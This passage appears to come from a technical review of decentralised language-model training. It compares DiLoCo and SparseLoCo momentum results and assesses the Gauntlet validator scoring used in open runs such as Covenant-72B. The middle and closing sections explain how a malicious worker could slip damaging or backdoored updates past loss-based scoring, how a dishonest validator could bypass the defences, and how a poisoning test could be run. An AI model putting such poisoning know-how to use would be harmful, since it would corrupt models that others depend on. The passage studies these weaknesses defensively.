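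They first tested whether the momentum had to be shared. Each worker kept its own outer momentum buffer and sent its Nesterov direction, and the system averaged these directions. This is the worker-side version of DiLoCo described earlier, but without a robust aggregation rule. All tests in this table used 512-million-parameter models, eight workers and 15 inner steps per round.

| Method | Final loss |
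|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 2.760 |
| DiLoCo without outer momentum | 2.868 |
| Outer momentum on each worker | 2.759 |
| The same, removing the largest 25% of stored entries each round | 2.761 |
| SparseLoCo, sending about 3% of entries | 2.70 |

Moving the momentum to the workers did not hurt performance, which is the expected result under plain averaging. Removing the momentum without replacing it did hurt performance. SparseLoCo reached a lower loss than DiLoCo with messages about 30 times smaller.

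Sarfi and colleagues therefore interpret error feedback as a local approximation of outer momentum. When workers send nearly all the entries of their updates, little remains in their error-feedback buffers, and SparseLoCo's performance falls towards that of DiLoCo without momentum. Covenant-72B's workers sent only about 1.6% of entries, so its good results are not evidence that a run can work without any memory of past updates.

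The momentum decay mattered less. At the setting in the table, decays of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.999 gave losses of 2.71, 2.70 and 2.72. An operator worried about corrupted data could probably choose 0.9 with little increase in loss. What remains of a corrupted update in the momentum would then halve in 6.6 rounds, compared with 13.5 at 0.95.

### Scoring updates from strangers

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet to choose which updates to merge. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues introduced Gauntlet in an earlier open run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). Gauntlet runs on a blockchain that also pays participants according to their scores.

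A *validator* measures the model's loss on a small sample of data, applies one worker's update with a reduced step, and measures the loss again. The worker's score is the fall in loss. Scores vary a lot between rounds, so the validator ranks the workers it has just tested and uses the ranking to update a long-term rating for each. To catch workers that copy someone else's update, it also compares the improvement on a worker's assigned data with the improvement on other data. Quicker checks cover late submissions, wrong formats and models that are out of sync.

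In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator tested five workers per round while 15 updates entered the merge, so at least ten updates were merged without a loss test. Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a worker could send one damaging update before the system lowered that worker's rating. Outer momentum would make this weakness worse by carrying part of the damaging update into later rounds through a shared momentum buffer, which neither DeMo nor SparseLoCo has.

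Loss scores are also a poor way to find backdoors. A worker could train normally and add a small hidden behaviour to its update. The loss on ordinary text would still fall, so the update could get a good score.

Covenant-72B's second safeguard scaled updates relative to their median length. If the median length is 3 and an attacker sends a vector of length 300, scaling it down to 3 limits its contribution to an average of 17 updates to about 0.18. This step comes before the outer update, as did the filters in the controlled experiments. The 1.2-billion-parameter run gave every update the same length. Lidin and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine workers, but they give no measurements.

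Replacing the average with a median for each weight would not have worked here. With 17 sparse updates, the median is zero unless at least nine workers send a non-zero value for the same weight, so most of the honest workers' progress would be lost.

Gauntlet also depends on honest validators. Participation in the 1.2-billion-parameter run was open, but the validator with the most money at stake supplied the official checkpoints and the list of accepted workers. If that validator had been dishonest, it could have bypassed the defences against malicious workers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, found that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised.

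### Openness and momentum

Sarfi and colleagues also mention an open run with eight billion parameters that used SparseLoCo. No run in this group combined open participation with shared outer momentum. All three open runs (1.2, 8 and 72 billion parameters) kept their outer memory on the workers, and INTELLECT-1, the run with shared outer momentum, admitted only approved participants.

Covenant-72B shows that a large open run can work without shared outer momentum, but not that momentum would have made the run fail. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens in a conventional data centre. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%, but those models were smaller and used different data and training methods, so the gaps are not evidence about resistance to attack.

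The reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B do not describe any submission that damaged the model. This is only weak evidence of safety, because open participants had a financial reason to copy work or inflate their scores but not necessarily to ruin the model, and a successful backdoor might still be undiscovered. The teams also did not publish tests of attacks on their own live runs.

Both teams released intermediate checkpoints. Researchers could continue training from one checkpoint with and without outer momentum, insert the same malicious update into a single round, and compare each run with an unpoisoned copy. This test would take much less compute than another full run.
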